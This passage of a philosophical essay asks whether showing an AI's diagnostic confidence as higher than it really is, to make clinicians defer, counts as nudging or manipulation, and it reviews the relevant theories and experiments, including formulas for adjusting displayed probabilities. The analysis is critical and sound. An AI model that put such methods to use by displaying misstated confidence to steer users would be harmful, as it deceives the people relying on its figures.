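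*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives a comparison that shows how little the concession allows. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a clinician will inevitably misread some figures, but it doesn't follow that a designer may choose a figure because of how the clinician will misread it.

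The second concession concerns measures that counteract a weakness without pushing people towards any particular option. Hausman and Welch mention cooling-off periods and rules that require people to make a choice, which seem to strengthen a person's ability to choose rationally. A pause before the clinician confirms a diagnosis, whether or not it agrees with the AI's, would qualify. The adjusted display arguably counteracts a weakness too, but it also pushes the clinician towards the AI's answer whenever the two disagree, because the formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used always boosts the answer that the AI already favours.

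A designer could get closer to the concession by adjusting the display only to correct misreading. Suppose the hospital asked each clinician how many of 100 answers marked 80% they would expect to be right, and chose the display that brought their reply to 80. It would show higher figures to people who read them too low and lower figures to people who read them too high, as Li and Steyvers's participants did at first. The overconfident clinician's screen would stay at 80%, because that clinician already understands the figure. The Stanford curve, which Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to people's final answers, instead offsets whatever keeps people from following good advice, including overconfidence and habit as well as misreading.

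The third concession distinguishes shaping that adds distortion to a decision from shaping that leaves it no more distorted than it would otherwise have been. Subliminal advertising adds distortion. Carolyn's cafeteria display does not, because the position of the dishes would have influenced some students however she arranged them. Whether the adjusted display adds distortion depends heavily on the clinician.

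The adjusted display reduces the distortion for the clinician who misreads 80% as 70%. It leaves the overconfident clinician with two false beliefs instead of one, putting their own accuracy at 85% and the AI's at 90%, when the true figures are 75% and 80%. Because both estimates are ten points too high, the clinician correctly concludes that the AI is five points better than they are. Someone who cares only about the choice between the two diagnoses could say that the display has removed the distortion.

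Clinicians use the same beliefs for more than one decision, so an adjustment that improves one decision can make another worse. Suppose a follow-up test is worth doing whenever the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 12%. With the honest display, the overconfident clinician keeps their own diagnosis, thinks there is a 15% chance that it is wrong, and orders the test. With the inflated display, a clinician who adopts the AI's figure along with its answer ends up with the better diagnosis, but thinks the chance of error is 10% and doesn't order the test, even though the true chance is 20%.

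For some clinicians, then, the display meets the third concession. Hausman and Welch still object that someone who deliberately shapes another person's choice imposes their will on that person, even if the choice would have been just as distorted without them. This is the most contestable part of the argument. If the clinician wants the right diagnosis and ends up with accurate beliefs, it is hard to identify any wish the designer has overridden, other than a wish to see the real figure.

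### Spotting a single altered number

Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal messages too, and the philosopher Luc Bovens asked how they could consistently do so while defending the cafeteria. In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008), he points out that a government could announce subliminal messages as easily as nudges. An announcement provides only what he calls type interference transparency, which means that people know what kind of influence is in use. Thaler and Sunstein must therefore also want what he calls token interference transparency, which means that people can recognise each instance. The cafeteria meets this condition because students can see that the fruit is at eye level, whereas nobody can see a subliminal image.

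Bovens asks only that nudges be transparent in principle, so that a watchful person could detect each one, identify its intention, and object if the government has overstepped its mandate. He doesn't require a sign beside the food explaining why the fruit comes first, because nudges "work best in the dark" and a full explanation would weaken them. But it isn't enough for experts with special equipment to be able to detect them. A majority may have voted for nudges, and the minority who dislike them need to be able to detect them for themselves.

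A hospital that told its clinicians "we adjust confidence figures to support good decisions" would be transparent about the type of intervention. But a clinician looking at one scan still could not tell whether its figure had been adjusted, because an adjusted 90% looks exactly like a real 90%. In this respect, the number is closer to the subliminal image than to the fruit.

A clinician could check the displayed confidence by keeping records, but this would be slow. Suppose answers marked 90% are right only 80% of the time. The clinician would need to learn the outcomes of about 70 of them to have a four-in-five chance of showing, by a standard statistical test, that they are right less than 90% of the time. The range of displayed figures might also be a clue, because the adjustment that turns 80% into 90% (α = 1 and β = 0.8 in the Stanford formula) never produces a confidence below 69%.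 But neither finding would show that the designer intended to inflate the figures, since many neural networks are overconfident by accident.

Publishing the formula would meet Bovens's condition, because clinicians could then convert any displayed figure back to the original. This works only if the display preserves the differences between answers. The Stanford side experiment used a uniformly high display, so no conversion table could recover the original figures. Placing the original figure one click away would also meet the condition, even if few people clicked.

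A vote among the hospital's clinicians would not settle the matter either. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) argues that people can consent to being manipulated, like an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of to help him stop drinking. But a majority can't consent for everyone else, because the objection to manipulation belongs to each individual.

Bovens also gives the designer some support, because nudges worry him less when they bring people's actions into line with their own overall preferences, as when someone has a clear goal but lacks the knowledge to reach it. He contrasts these with cases in which people change course once they understand what is influencing them. People buying a new car, for example, often add an expensive radio they would never buy the next day, and they try to be more consistent when someone points this out. A clinician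 who learned everything relevant, including the AI's real record, their own record and their habit of misreading the AI's confidence, would follow the AI. The adjustment therefore leads the clinician to do what they would do with full knowledge, but it withholds part of that knowledge.

### What counts as manipulation

Whether the adjusted display is manipulation depends partly on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers disagree about that. Most recent definitions don't require the influence to bypass reason completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that requiring a complete bypass sets the bar too high if the standard cases are hypnosis and subliminal messages as people popularly imagine them, because even guilt trips and peer pressure wouldn't count. The clinician's display wouldn't count either, since the clinician reads the figure, compares it with their own record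 and draws a sensible conclusion. The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudges bypass reasoning at all.

In *Fifty Shades*, Sunstein calls an influence manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to think a choice through, and more manipulative the further it falls short. Without the word "sufficiently", a friend's cheerful tone of voice would count. In an example close to the clinician's, officials tell people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change a habit, when the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein considers this at least mildly manipulative, even though the statement is true.

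Although the 90% is false rather than just misleading, it does not clearly fail Sunstein's test, because the clinician deliberates well from a false premise. A later definition handles this better. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), which has the same title as the first chapter of Sunstein's book *Manipulation*, describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Giving a careful reasoner a false number engages that capacity without respecting it. Under this wording, the adjustment looks manipulative for the overconfident clinician and probably for the other one too.

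Robert Noggle defined manipulation in the 1990s as getting someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the ideals for them. The ideal belief about the AI is that it is right 80% of the time. The display moves the misreader's belief towards that ideal and the overconfident clinician's belief away from it, so only the second counts as manipulation. For Noggle, though, it matters whether the influencer is trying to move the other person away from what the influencer thinks they ought to believe. A designer who sincerely thought that clinicians would end up with accurate beliefs would be mistaken about the overconfident one, but would not have manipulated that clinician.

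The philosopher Anne Barnhill added to Noggle's account that the shortfall must typically or probably be against the person's self-interest. Under her definition, a benevolent adjustment might not count as manipulation. Sunstein rejects the addition because a salesperson can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, and they see it as working by exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. The clinician sees the number on the screen but not the alteration that sways them, so the influence is hidden even if the designer means well. A defender could reply that the designer is offsetting the clinician's tendency to misread the number, not exploiting it. But the adjustment also depends on the clinician having to take the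 number on trust, which is another weakness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this definition for leaving out open forms of manipulation, such as nagging. That doesn't help the designer, whose influence is hidden. The designer has a better reply, which is that hidden influences are common. Clinicians may trust a figure more because it appears in a clear typeface, and few people would call the choice of typeface manipulation. Alan Strudler's account, which the encyclopedia also discusses, distinguishes the typeface from the adjusted confidence figure. He considers an influence manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. A clinician who learned about the typeface's effect would probably carry on as before, but one who learned that 90% stood for 80% might well go back to overruling the AI.

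Michael Klenk defines manipulation by what the influencer cares about, not by what is hidden. On his account, manipulators choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Even people with excellent motives can do this, because they may want someone to choose well without caring whether that person sees why the choice is good. A designer who adjusts the display only to improve clinicians' final accuracy, and would mark every answer 90% if that worked better, is manipulating them in Klenk's sense. A designer who tests how clinicians interpret the figures, and shows 90% so that they will understand that the AI is right 80% of the time, is not, even if both designers display the same number.

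Of these definitions, only Barnhill's gives much weight to whether the influence benefits the person. Good intentions matter more to the separate question of whether manipulation is justified. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein treats these as two questions and thinks that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. *Fifty Shades* treats a highly manipulative act by a benign and well-informed person as acceptable on grounds of welfare but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. The adjusted display seems to fit this description when the designer has measured the clinicians correctly. Someone who approves of the display because of the five extra correct diagnoses can therefore still agree that it is manipulative.

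However, Sunstein also thinks that even justified manipulation should not usually be covert. His exceptions include young children, kidnappers and people whose addiction endangers their lives. A competent clinician at work is none of these, although patients' need for a correct diagnosis might support a new exception.

### Sunstein's reply

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2016) answers the charge that nudges threaten human agency. He argues that agency is "fully retained" because nudges leave freedom of choice intact and because people always exercise agency within some choice architecture. He adds that many nudges, like a GPS, promote agency by making it easier for people to get where they already want to go.

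The reply works against anyone who thinks that nudges remove options, but not against Hausman and Welch, who grant that freedom survives and object to the loss of control over one's own evaluation. Suppose a GPS shows 50 minutes for a motorway route that really takes 40, because its designers want drivers to take a safer road. Drivers could still choose the motorway, and most of them presumably want to arrive alive. But few who found out would say that they had fully kept their agency. The adjusted display resembles this GPS more closely than the one in Sunstein's example, except when a clinician reads the figures too low. That clinician is like a driver who always subtracts ten minutes from the estimate, and so gets the right time from the wrong display.

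Hausman makes a related complaint about Sunstein's answers to critics. When the philosopher Sarah Conly objected that nudges outmanoeuvre people by appealing to their irrationality, Sunstein replied that many nudges are educative. That is true of warnings and reminders, but it doesn't address the nudges Conly had in mind.

Sunstein accepts conditions that the adjusted display would have to meet. In the 2016 essay he endorses much of an argument by Chris Mills, who holds that a nudge can promote autonomy if it helps people pursue their own goals, is easy to refuse, and has makers who guarantee publicity and transparency. Mills also warns that selective framing of information can threaten autonomy by controlling what people know. An undisclosed adjustment serves the clinician's own goal and is easy to refuse, but it is not transparent. According to a summary of Sunstein (2025) in *Manipulation-Free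 Nudging, 2*, a convincing ethical objection is less likely when nudges have legitimate ends, are "fully transparent" and are open to public scrutiny. In *Ethical Nudging*, Sunstein (2026) acknowledges a risk that some nudges count as manipulation, and gives the example of "dark patterns", which are interface designs that trick users.

The reply is also in tension with Sunstein's later view, in *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), that manipulation and lies are wrong on Kantian grounds because they "deprive people of agency". A lie usually leaves its victim with the same options as before, so if lies can take away agency, keeping one's options is not enough to keep one's agency. The clinician's freedom to overrule the AI therefore doesn't show that the adjusted figure respects the clinician's agency.

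## The view that a nudge can work by giving reasons

Hausman and Welch object to nudges because they influence people by something other than rational persuasion. Thaler and Sunstein reply that such influences are everywhere, so people might as well put them to good use. In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), Neil Levy rejects a premise both sides share, that nudges bypass people's reasoning. He argues that a well-designed nudge gives people reasons, and that refusing to nudge, rather than nudging, threatens their autonomy because it deprives them of good reasons for acting.

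### What counts as reasoning

Levy defines a reason as a consideration for or against doing or believing something. People respond to a reason appropriately when it changes their inclination to act, or their degree of belief, in a way that reflects its actual force. A reasoning mechanism is any part of the mind whose function is to respond to reasons in this way. By this definition, the mechanism need not be slow or conscious.

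Writers on nudges often divide thinking into two kinds, slow and effortful or fast and automatic, and treat only the slow kind as reasoning. Most nudges work on fast thinking, so they seem to bypass reason. Levy denies that intelligence divides this way. Expert handball players, for example, choose worse moves when they have more time to reflect. Slow thinking also fails when it starts from falsehoods such as fake news, but nobody concludes from this that it isn't reasoning.

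Ballot order is a hard case for Levy. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage, although the order is usually alphabetical or drawn by lot. In Australia, where voting is compulsory and voters have to number every candidate, one estimate is that 0.7% of voters number them from top to bottom. The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order as his main example of behaviour that isn't responsive to reasons. Levy argues that people tend to treat a prominent option as one that somebody recommends, and that following recommendations is usually sensible. On his account, ballot order affects voters through a reasoning mechanism that misfires because nobody has recommended anyone.

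Someone is often making a recommendation when they set a default. Many of the employees whom Madrian and Shea studied seem to have taken their company's 3% default as advice, and on Levy's view they were reasoning. If 3% was too little for them, the company had given them a bad reason. Levy also discusses an experiment in which researchers described a patient to lung specialists. Of those who had to decide for themselves, 54% ordered a CT scan. Others learned that a scan was already on order, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called the difference a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what the clinical facts support.

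Displayed confidence fits this account better than ballot papers or cafeteria shelves do. "Pneumonia, 80%" is plainly a recommendation with a stated strength, whereas it takes an argument to show that putting fruit at eye level is a recommendation at all. A clinician who weighs the 80% figure against their own record is reasoning, whether or not the figure is honest. But Levy doesn't think this makes every such influence acceptable. He argues that nudges that give people bad reasons undermine autonomy, just as lies do, even though lies don't bypass reasoning either. So the dispute about the 90% display is about whether it is a good reason.

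### Nudges to reason

Levy (2017) had defended a narrower claim two years earlier in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. He used the term "nudges to reason" for nudges that change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the correction of political myths. In one study, corrections of myths about President Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative channel reported them and cited a conservative think tank. When the channel and the think tank were liberal, the corrections made conservatives' attitudes to Obama more negative. Other research found that people on both sides believed a correction from someone with a motive to deny it, such as a Republican rejecting a myth about Obama's health reforms.

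Levy argues that picking the messenger for this effect need not exploit a bias, because people are right to care about the source even when the evidence is the same. Someone with a good record deserves more trust, and someone who testifies against their own interests probably has strong evidence. In a BMJ blog post, *Nudges in a post truth world* (2017), he suggested that a similar defence might work for defaults, since accepting them may reflect an evolved tendency to defer to the wisdom of the group.

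He also suggested that a process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. His defence doesn't cover nudges that work through a process that fails this test, even if they bring people's beliefs closer to the evidence. One example is a process that evolved to raise many false alarms because missing a real threat was so dangerous.

The adjusted display may be one of them. If the clinician reads 80% as 70% because they misunderstand percentages, the display works through an error, and a habit of misunderstanding doesn't reliably support good deliberation. But suppose the clinician discounts the figure because other AI systems have overstated their confidence. Levy counts that kind of caution about sources as reasoning, and a designer who raises the figure to cancel it out is bypassing a sensible safeguard. The clinician would be better off with evidence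 that this AI's figures are reliable.

Geoff Keeling, a critic of Levy, thinks that the question of whether nudges bypass reasoning is a distraction. His *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics* (2017) argues that nudges are wrong when they deceive people, and that people can be deceived even when their reasoning is working perfectly. Suppose you have to choose between A and B, and there are two relevant pieces of evidence. Either one alone favours A, but together they favour B. Someone who shows you only one of them has exploited your reasoning without damaging it.

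Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, replied that deception is disrespectful whatever its mechanism, and that people can deceive with arguments too, so deception isn't a special problem for nudges. The reply works as a defence of nudges in general, but it doesn't help the adjusted display, whose critics object to the deception.

In Keeling's example, the missing evidence leads you to the wrong option, whereas the clinician reaches the diagnosis that the full evidence supports. Keeling would probably not accept this difference as a justification. He holds that because people can weigh evidence, they are entitled to be treated as if they had weighed it, even when studies show that they often don't. On that view, a designer who has measured how badly clinicians read percentages still isn't entitled to correct for it without their knowledge.

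### The display or the belief

Levy's definition requires people to respond to a reason in proportion to its actual force. The AI is right on 80% of these scans, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. A display of 90% implies odds of 9 to 1, more than twice as high. But the clinician who discounts displayed confidence takes 90% to mean about 80%, which is accurate. Whether the 90% display counts as a good reason depends on whether Levy's requirement applies to the displayed figure or to the belief the clinician forms from it.

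| Clinician | Figure shown | Is the figure accurate? | Belief about the AI | Is the belief accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads figures too low | 80% | Yes | 70% | No, too low |
| Reads figures too low | 90% | No, too high | 80% | Yes |
| Overconfident, reads figures correctly | 80% | Yes | 80% | Yes |
| Overconfident, reads figures correctly | 90% | No, too high | 90% | No, too high |

For the clinician who reads figures too low, the honest 80% is a good reason and the 90% a bad one if we judge by the display, but the reverse is true if we judge by the belief it produces. For the overconfident clinician, the honest figure is better on both measures. That clinician's mistake is about their own accuracy, and a false figure for the AI gives them no reason to correct it.

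Levy's account offers some support for each measure. He defines an appropriate response in terms of changes in people's beliefs and inclinations, which suggests looking at the belief. But his remedy for fake news is to give conscious deliberation more accurate information, which suggests looking at the display. For fast, automatic processes, his remedy is to fit the surroundings to the way the process works. A percentage probably involves both kinds of thinking, because the clinician consciously compares it with their own record but may have only an automatic sense of how much 80% is. A designer focused on the comparison would show 80%, while one focused on the automatic sense might show 90%.

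One reason to judge by the display is that the 90% figure produces a true belief only if the clinician responds to it wrongly. A clinician who took the figure at face value would falsely believe that the AI is right 90% of the time. In Levy's examples of good nudges, people reach the right conclusion because their reasoning works properly, whereas here the display's error and the clinician's error cancel out. If the clinician learns to read percentages correctly, the display will start to mislead them.

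Other people may also see the figure. If the clinician copies "90%" into the patient's notes, a surgeon who reads percentages correctly will think a wrong diagnosis is half as likely as it really is. Judging the figure by the belief it produces makes most sense when only one person reads and relies on it, and the designer has measured how that person reads it.

Judging only by the belief also has an awkward implication, as an argument by the philosopher Thomas Douglas helps to show. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas imagines a prison cafeteria so cool that prisoners drink too little water. The staff spray a hormone into the air that makes people thirsty, and they tell the prisoners, who have nowhere else to eat. Suppose the hormone has a stronger effect on people who are more dehydrated, so that the prisoners' response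 follows how much reason they have to drink. Douglas argues that on the most plausible reading of Levy's view, the spray then gives the prisoners a reason. Yet it hardly seems to treat them as rational agents. Defenders of nudges therefore have to explain how the spray differs from a nudge or accept that it doesn't.

A similar drug could raise the clinician's trust in the AI by exactly ten points. Combined with an honest display of 80%, it would produce the same belief as the adjusted display. Someone who judges only by the accuracy of the belief has no reason to prefer the adjusted display. A defender can reply that the clinician can see the figure, think about it and argue with it, none of which is true of the drug. But this reply relies on the clinician's reasoning about the figure, so it is hard to also claim that the figure's accuracy doesn't matter.

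Douglas also distinguishes perceiving a recommendation from recognising one. Someone who takes every receipt on the pavement as a recommendation to visit the shop perceives recommendations but doesn't recognise them, even if somebody did drop one receipt for that purpose. To recognise a recommendation, a person must be somewhat sensitive to whether it is really there. By the same standard, a clinician responds to the strength of the AI's evidence only if the displayed confidence varies with it. The Stanford formula can pass this test, because a higher real confidence always produces a higher displayed one as long as α is above zero. The uniformly high display from the Stanford side experiment fails, because it gives an obvious case and a near guess the same number. That display improved people's accuracy about as much as the fitted curve did, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a display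 works by giving reasons about the particular case.

### Making the true number clearer

The hospital could instead leave the figure at 80% and make it easier to understand, for instance by showing 100 dots with 80 filled in. It could also show how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the clinician. In the invented example, the AI is right in 20 of the 35 disagreements, so the screen could show "When you and the AI disagree on scans like this, the AI is right 4 times in 7". That figure is directly relevant to the decision, and it gives the overconfident clinician a reason that the 90% display does not.

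The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer favours this kind of remedy. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), he describes teaching laypeople and experts to use clearer representations, such as absolute risks. He objects to justifying nudges by people's lack of rationality, though not to nudging itself. He argues that this justification blames the individual mind for problems that institutions help to cause, and wrongly suggests that education is hopeless. The case for the 90% display relies on this kind of justification, since it treats the clinician's misreading as fixed.

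Clearer displays may also work quickly and without much thought, but they can still give reasons. In *Nudging for Judging that p* (2025), Piedrahita and Vermaire give the example of taking a new iPhone out of your pocket in front of a friend. The friend immediately and automatically believes that you have one, but you have only shown them the evidence. In their view, nudges are distinctive because the relevance of the information doesn't explain their effect. If the clinician follows the AI because the dots make its record clear, the relevance of the information fully explains the change.

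Showing the AI's true confidence more clearly passes whether one judges by the display or by clinicians' beliefs, as long as they understand it better. If they still read it as 70%, it passes only by the display. Adjusting the number to correct for how people weigh probabilities could then still improve their beliefs, but it would show them a number that isn't the AI's real confidence.

### Good reasoning as a lever

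Levy thinks it counts in favour of nudges that people reason while being nudged. Jared Parmer accepts that they can reason well but sees a danger in it. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer 2023) describes nudges as working through heuristics, simple rules that settle a decision on a few considerations. One such rule is to choose the first option that is good enough. Many of these rules are sensible, and people can set them aside when they see a better way to decide. Parmer is sympathetic to Levy but thinks his talk of "misfiring" needs more support, because calling a mechanism fast and automatic doesn't explain what it is or what would count as its failing.

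Parmer worries that a designer can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designer's ends. The clinician follows a good rule, trusting either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more accurate. A designer who knows this only has to display a confidence figure that the clinician will read as higher than their own accuracy, and the clinician will defer to the AI. The more faithfully the clinician applies the rule, the more predictable the result, while the designer can't influence a colleague who ignores confidence figures this way. A company that wanted its AI to look indispensable could use the same method, and the clinician's reasoning would be just as good. So the display could be manipulative even when the clinician reasons well.

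### Whether the clinician knows

Suppose the display works as intended, and the clinician who reads figures too low now correctly believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. The clinician may know this or may only have been steered into a true belief. "Epistemic nudging" is nudging that produces justified beliefs or knowledge. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that it is possible even when the nudge bypasses reasoning altogether.

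In Grundmann's example, a court has convicted John, a charismatic party leader, of murder. The evidence is overwhelming, but loyal party members won't believe he is guilty. Alicia, who handles the court's public relations, presents the trial in a way that makes John look suspicious and chooses ugly photographs of him. This makes one member, Mia, dislike John and therefore believe the verdict. Grundmann relies on the idea that knowledge is belief formed by a safe method, one that could not easily have led to a false belief. Believing bad things about people who look unpleasant is not a safe method. But the method can be safe if it includes Alicia, provided that she knows the truth, wants Mia to believe it, and steers people systematically and effectively. Grundmann grants that both this account of knowledge and the inclusion of Alicia in the method are controversial.

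On the same reasoning, the clinician's habit of reading figures too low is not a safe method by itself, since it leads to false beliefs about every AI with an honest display. The habit might be part of a safe method if a designer has measured it, wants the clinician to have an accurate idea of the AI, and adjusts every figure to correct for it. A designer who looks only at final diagnoses would produce an accurate belief about the AI by luck, if at all. At most, the clinician could come to know how accurate the AI is. The AI is wrong on 20 scans in 100, so a diagnosis that the clinician takes from it could easily have been false, whichever figure the screen shows.

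Grundmann adds a condition that is harder for the adjusted display to meet. Any evidence the person has against the belief must be outweighed or discredited by something else. Mia meets this condition because her evidence from the trial supports John's guilt. The clinician's main evidence about the AI is a figure of 90%, which supports the belief that the AI is right 90% of the time. The figure is therefore evidence against the true belief it causes, that the AI is right 80% of the time. A defender could answer that the clinician's evidence is the figure as the clinician understands it, which does support 80%. Whether that answer succeeds again depends on whether the force of a reason lies in the display or in the clinician's understanding of it.

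Matheson and Joly Chock (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, find Grundmann's account too generous because it lets people have knowledge with no reason to think their belief is true. They propose that a nudge can instead remove a bias that was keeping someone from believing what their evidence supports, so that the belief then rests on the evidence. Grundmann (2021), replying to critics of *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, agrees that this can happen but doubts that nudges usually work that way. A clearer display of the true figure could work this way, since it helps the clinician grasp evidence already on the screen, but the adjusted display can't, because it has replaced that evidence.

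Even a nudge that produces knowledge may leave people no better at acquiring it. Grundmann notes that a nudger who uses one bias to counteract another misses the chance to cure either. Epistemic paternalism means controlling the information people receive to make their beliefs more accurate. Fratantonio argues that strong forms of it may give people knowledge but are unlikely to make them better at forming beliefs in general.

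## Whether changing a probability counts as nudging at all

Critics and defenders of the 90% display mostly agree that it is a nudge but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Thaler and Sunstein's definition puts the label in doubt. An Econ, their ideally rational chooser, ignores the order of dishes in a cafeteria but responds to evidence, and a probability is evidence. An Econ who sees 90% concludes that the AI is right nine times in ten and acts on that. On this argument, a designer who changes 80% to 90% changes the information the choice is based on, rather than how the choice is presented.

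Much of the defence of adjusting the display depends on calling it a nudge. With cafeterias and pension defaults, the facts stay the same and only their arrangement changes. If the adjusted display isn't a nudge, arguments from those cases don't apply to it, and it needs its own defence.

### Applying the Econ test

Under Thaler and Sunstein's test, taken literally, the adjusted display is a nudge, because on the scans in the original example it alters the behaviour of a Human but not of an Econ. An Econ clinician who is right 75% of the time follows the AI whether it shows 80% or 90%. A Human clinician with the same accuracy who misreads 80% as 70% relies on their own judgement when the AI shows 80% but follows it when it shows 90%.

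On other scans, the adjustment would change an Econ's diagnoses. The setting of the Stanford formula that turns 80% into 90% also turns 70% into 84%. On 100 scans where the AI's real confidence is 70%, an Econ who sees the true figure keeps their own diagnoses and gets 75 right, while one who sees 84% follows the AI and gets 70 right. A designer could avoid this by altering only figures above 75%, but the change would still affect an Econ's next steps, such as whether to order a further test, because an Econ who sees 90% expects half as many errors as one who sees 80%.

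Hansen treats the Econ test as the basic one and holds that only options, preferences and information can change an Econ's behaviour. Hansen therefore rejects Sunstein's statement that providing information is "certainly a nudge". Hansen also distinguishes between parts of the same intervention. A reminder about a dental appointment contains information, which is not a nudge, but it also brings the appointment to mind at the right moment, which is a nudge because an Econ never forgets. The same distinction applies to a confidence display. Printing the 80% in large green type would be a nudge, because an Econ doesn't care about type, but replacing 80% with 90% would not, because that changes the information.

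Other definitions are broader. Congiu and Moscati (2022) report in *A review of nudges* that Sunstein's later definition covers any initiative that steers people but lets them go their own way. The adjusted display easily fits this definition, but so do a GPS and a plain educational campaign, and Congiu and Moscati object that such a definition often does little to distinguish nudges from ordinary policies. The adjusted display could also count as one of Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's informing nudges, like the river sign, but so could a false sign beside a safe river. If the adjusted display is a nudge only in the sense that the false sign is one, calling it a nudge is no argument in its favor.

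Changing a displayed probability may fail even Thaler and Sunstein's more permissive test, which concerns options and incentives. In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) use decision theory to try to make that test precise. They treat physical options, financial constraints, beliefs and preferences as the determinants of a choice, and count a change in any of them as a change in incentives, except that a nudge may add options. On that reading, a designer who changes a clinician's belief by enough to reverse a diagnosis has changed the clinician's incentives, probably significantly.

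The adjustment can count as a nudge if the designer publishes the formula. An Econ who knew the formula would convert 90% back to 80% and 84% back to 70%, and would act as if the screen showed the true figures. A Human might not bother to convert them, or might find that 90% conveys the AI's reliability better than 80% does. A disclosed adjustment therefore passes the Econ test, as long as each displayed figure corresponds to only one real figure, and an undisclosed one fails. But publishing the formula may also stop the adjustment from working.

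### The reply that the change offsets a misreading

A defender can answer that the display is built for human clinicians, not for Econs, the perfectly rational agents of nudge theory. If the model's estimate is 80% and the clinician takes a displayed 90% to mean 80%, then displaying 90% leaves the information unchanged, judged by the belief it produces.

Mongin and Cozic draw distinctions that help in assessing this reply. They find three ideas of a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's book and argue that none implies another. A nudge can be an intervention that barely alters the conditions of choice, one that works by using people's failures of rationality, or one that reduces the harm those failures do. For the clinician who reads figures too low, the adjusted display fits the third idea well but not the second, which is the one that corresponds to the Econ test.

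Hansen's definition requires that a nudge be called for by some bias and also work by making use of it. The adjusted display meets only the first requirement. A pension default works partly through inertia, so it would have less influence on an employee who overcame inertia. But a clinician who learned to read percentages correctly would respond to the displayed 90% more strongly than before, and wrongly. The display would influence clinicians even if they didn't misread percentages, but their response is correct only if they do.

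A single intervention can work in several ways at once. Congiu and Moscati discuss a five-cent charge on disposable shopping bags that almost halved demand, while a five-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had no significant effect. An Econ would respond to the five cents, but most of the charge's effect seems to come from people's dislike of losses. Changing a displayed probability may also work in more than one way. If the Stanford participants responded more to 80% than to 70% partly because of how large the number felt, raising the figure from 70% to 80% exploits a bias as well as changing the evidence. Congiu and Moscati would call an intervention a nudge if it exploits such biases at least in part and doesn't benefit only the nudger, though they admit that it can be hard to tell whether a given case qualifies.

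### A display based on prospect theory

The reply is most plausible where the misreading is well known, measured and common to most people. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, the computer scientist Meir Nizri and three colleagues took such a pattern from prospect theory, the account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight in their decisions and large ones too little. The standard formula for the weight of a probability p is

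w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the distortion. At γ = 1 the formula returns p unchanged, and the distortion grows as γ falls. Tversky and Kahneman's classic estimate for gains is 0.61. To find the weight of 80%, raise 0.8 to the power 0.61, which gives 0.873, and 0.2 to the same power, which gives 0.375. The sum is 1.247, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.437. Dividing 0.873 by 1.437 gives 0.61, so a stated 80% counts in a decision like about 61%.

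A designer can invert the formula to find the number that people will give the weight the true probability should have. For a true probability of 80%, that number is about 95%. Nizri and colleagues used a milder γ of 0.71, the value an international survey had found for people in the United States. The table shows the results for both values of γ, rounded to whole percentages.

| Calibrated probability | Its weight at γ = 0.61 | Figure to show at γ = 0.61 | Its weight at γ = 0.71 | Figure to show at γ = 0.71 |
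|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 42% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| 80% | 61% | 95% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 71% | 99% | 79% | 97% |

The probability to display depends a lot on γ, and Nizri and colleagues list their use of a general-purpose value as a limitation. They also replaced the exact inverse with a simpler formula, which they found to be within one percentage point of the exact result on average. The simpler formula overshoots near the top of the scale, turning 80% into about 94%.

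They tested the idea on two tasks, with 20 scenarios for each participant. In the first, 150 people saw a system's probability of rain, imagined they had planned an outdoor activity, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. In the second, 175 people played bank loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the system's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then change their rating. They gained or lost up to ten cents per decision, depending on whether the borrower repaid. In both tasks, participants then learned the real outcome and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

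Each participant saw one of five versions of the system. One showed a neural network's raw probabilities, and another showed calibrated ones. Two applied the prospect-theory correction, one to the raw probabilities and one to the calibrated ones. The last showed corrected probabilities paired with random outcomes, so the probabilities had no predictive value.

Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between each person's ratings and the system's predictions. Calibration alone raised the correlation slightly in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task. Calibration plus the correction gave the highest correlation in both tasks, and its lead over every other version was statistically significant, except over the corrected raw probabilities in the loan task. Trust was lower only for the random version. It did not differ significantly among the other four versions, or between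 the first scenario and the last.

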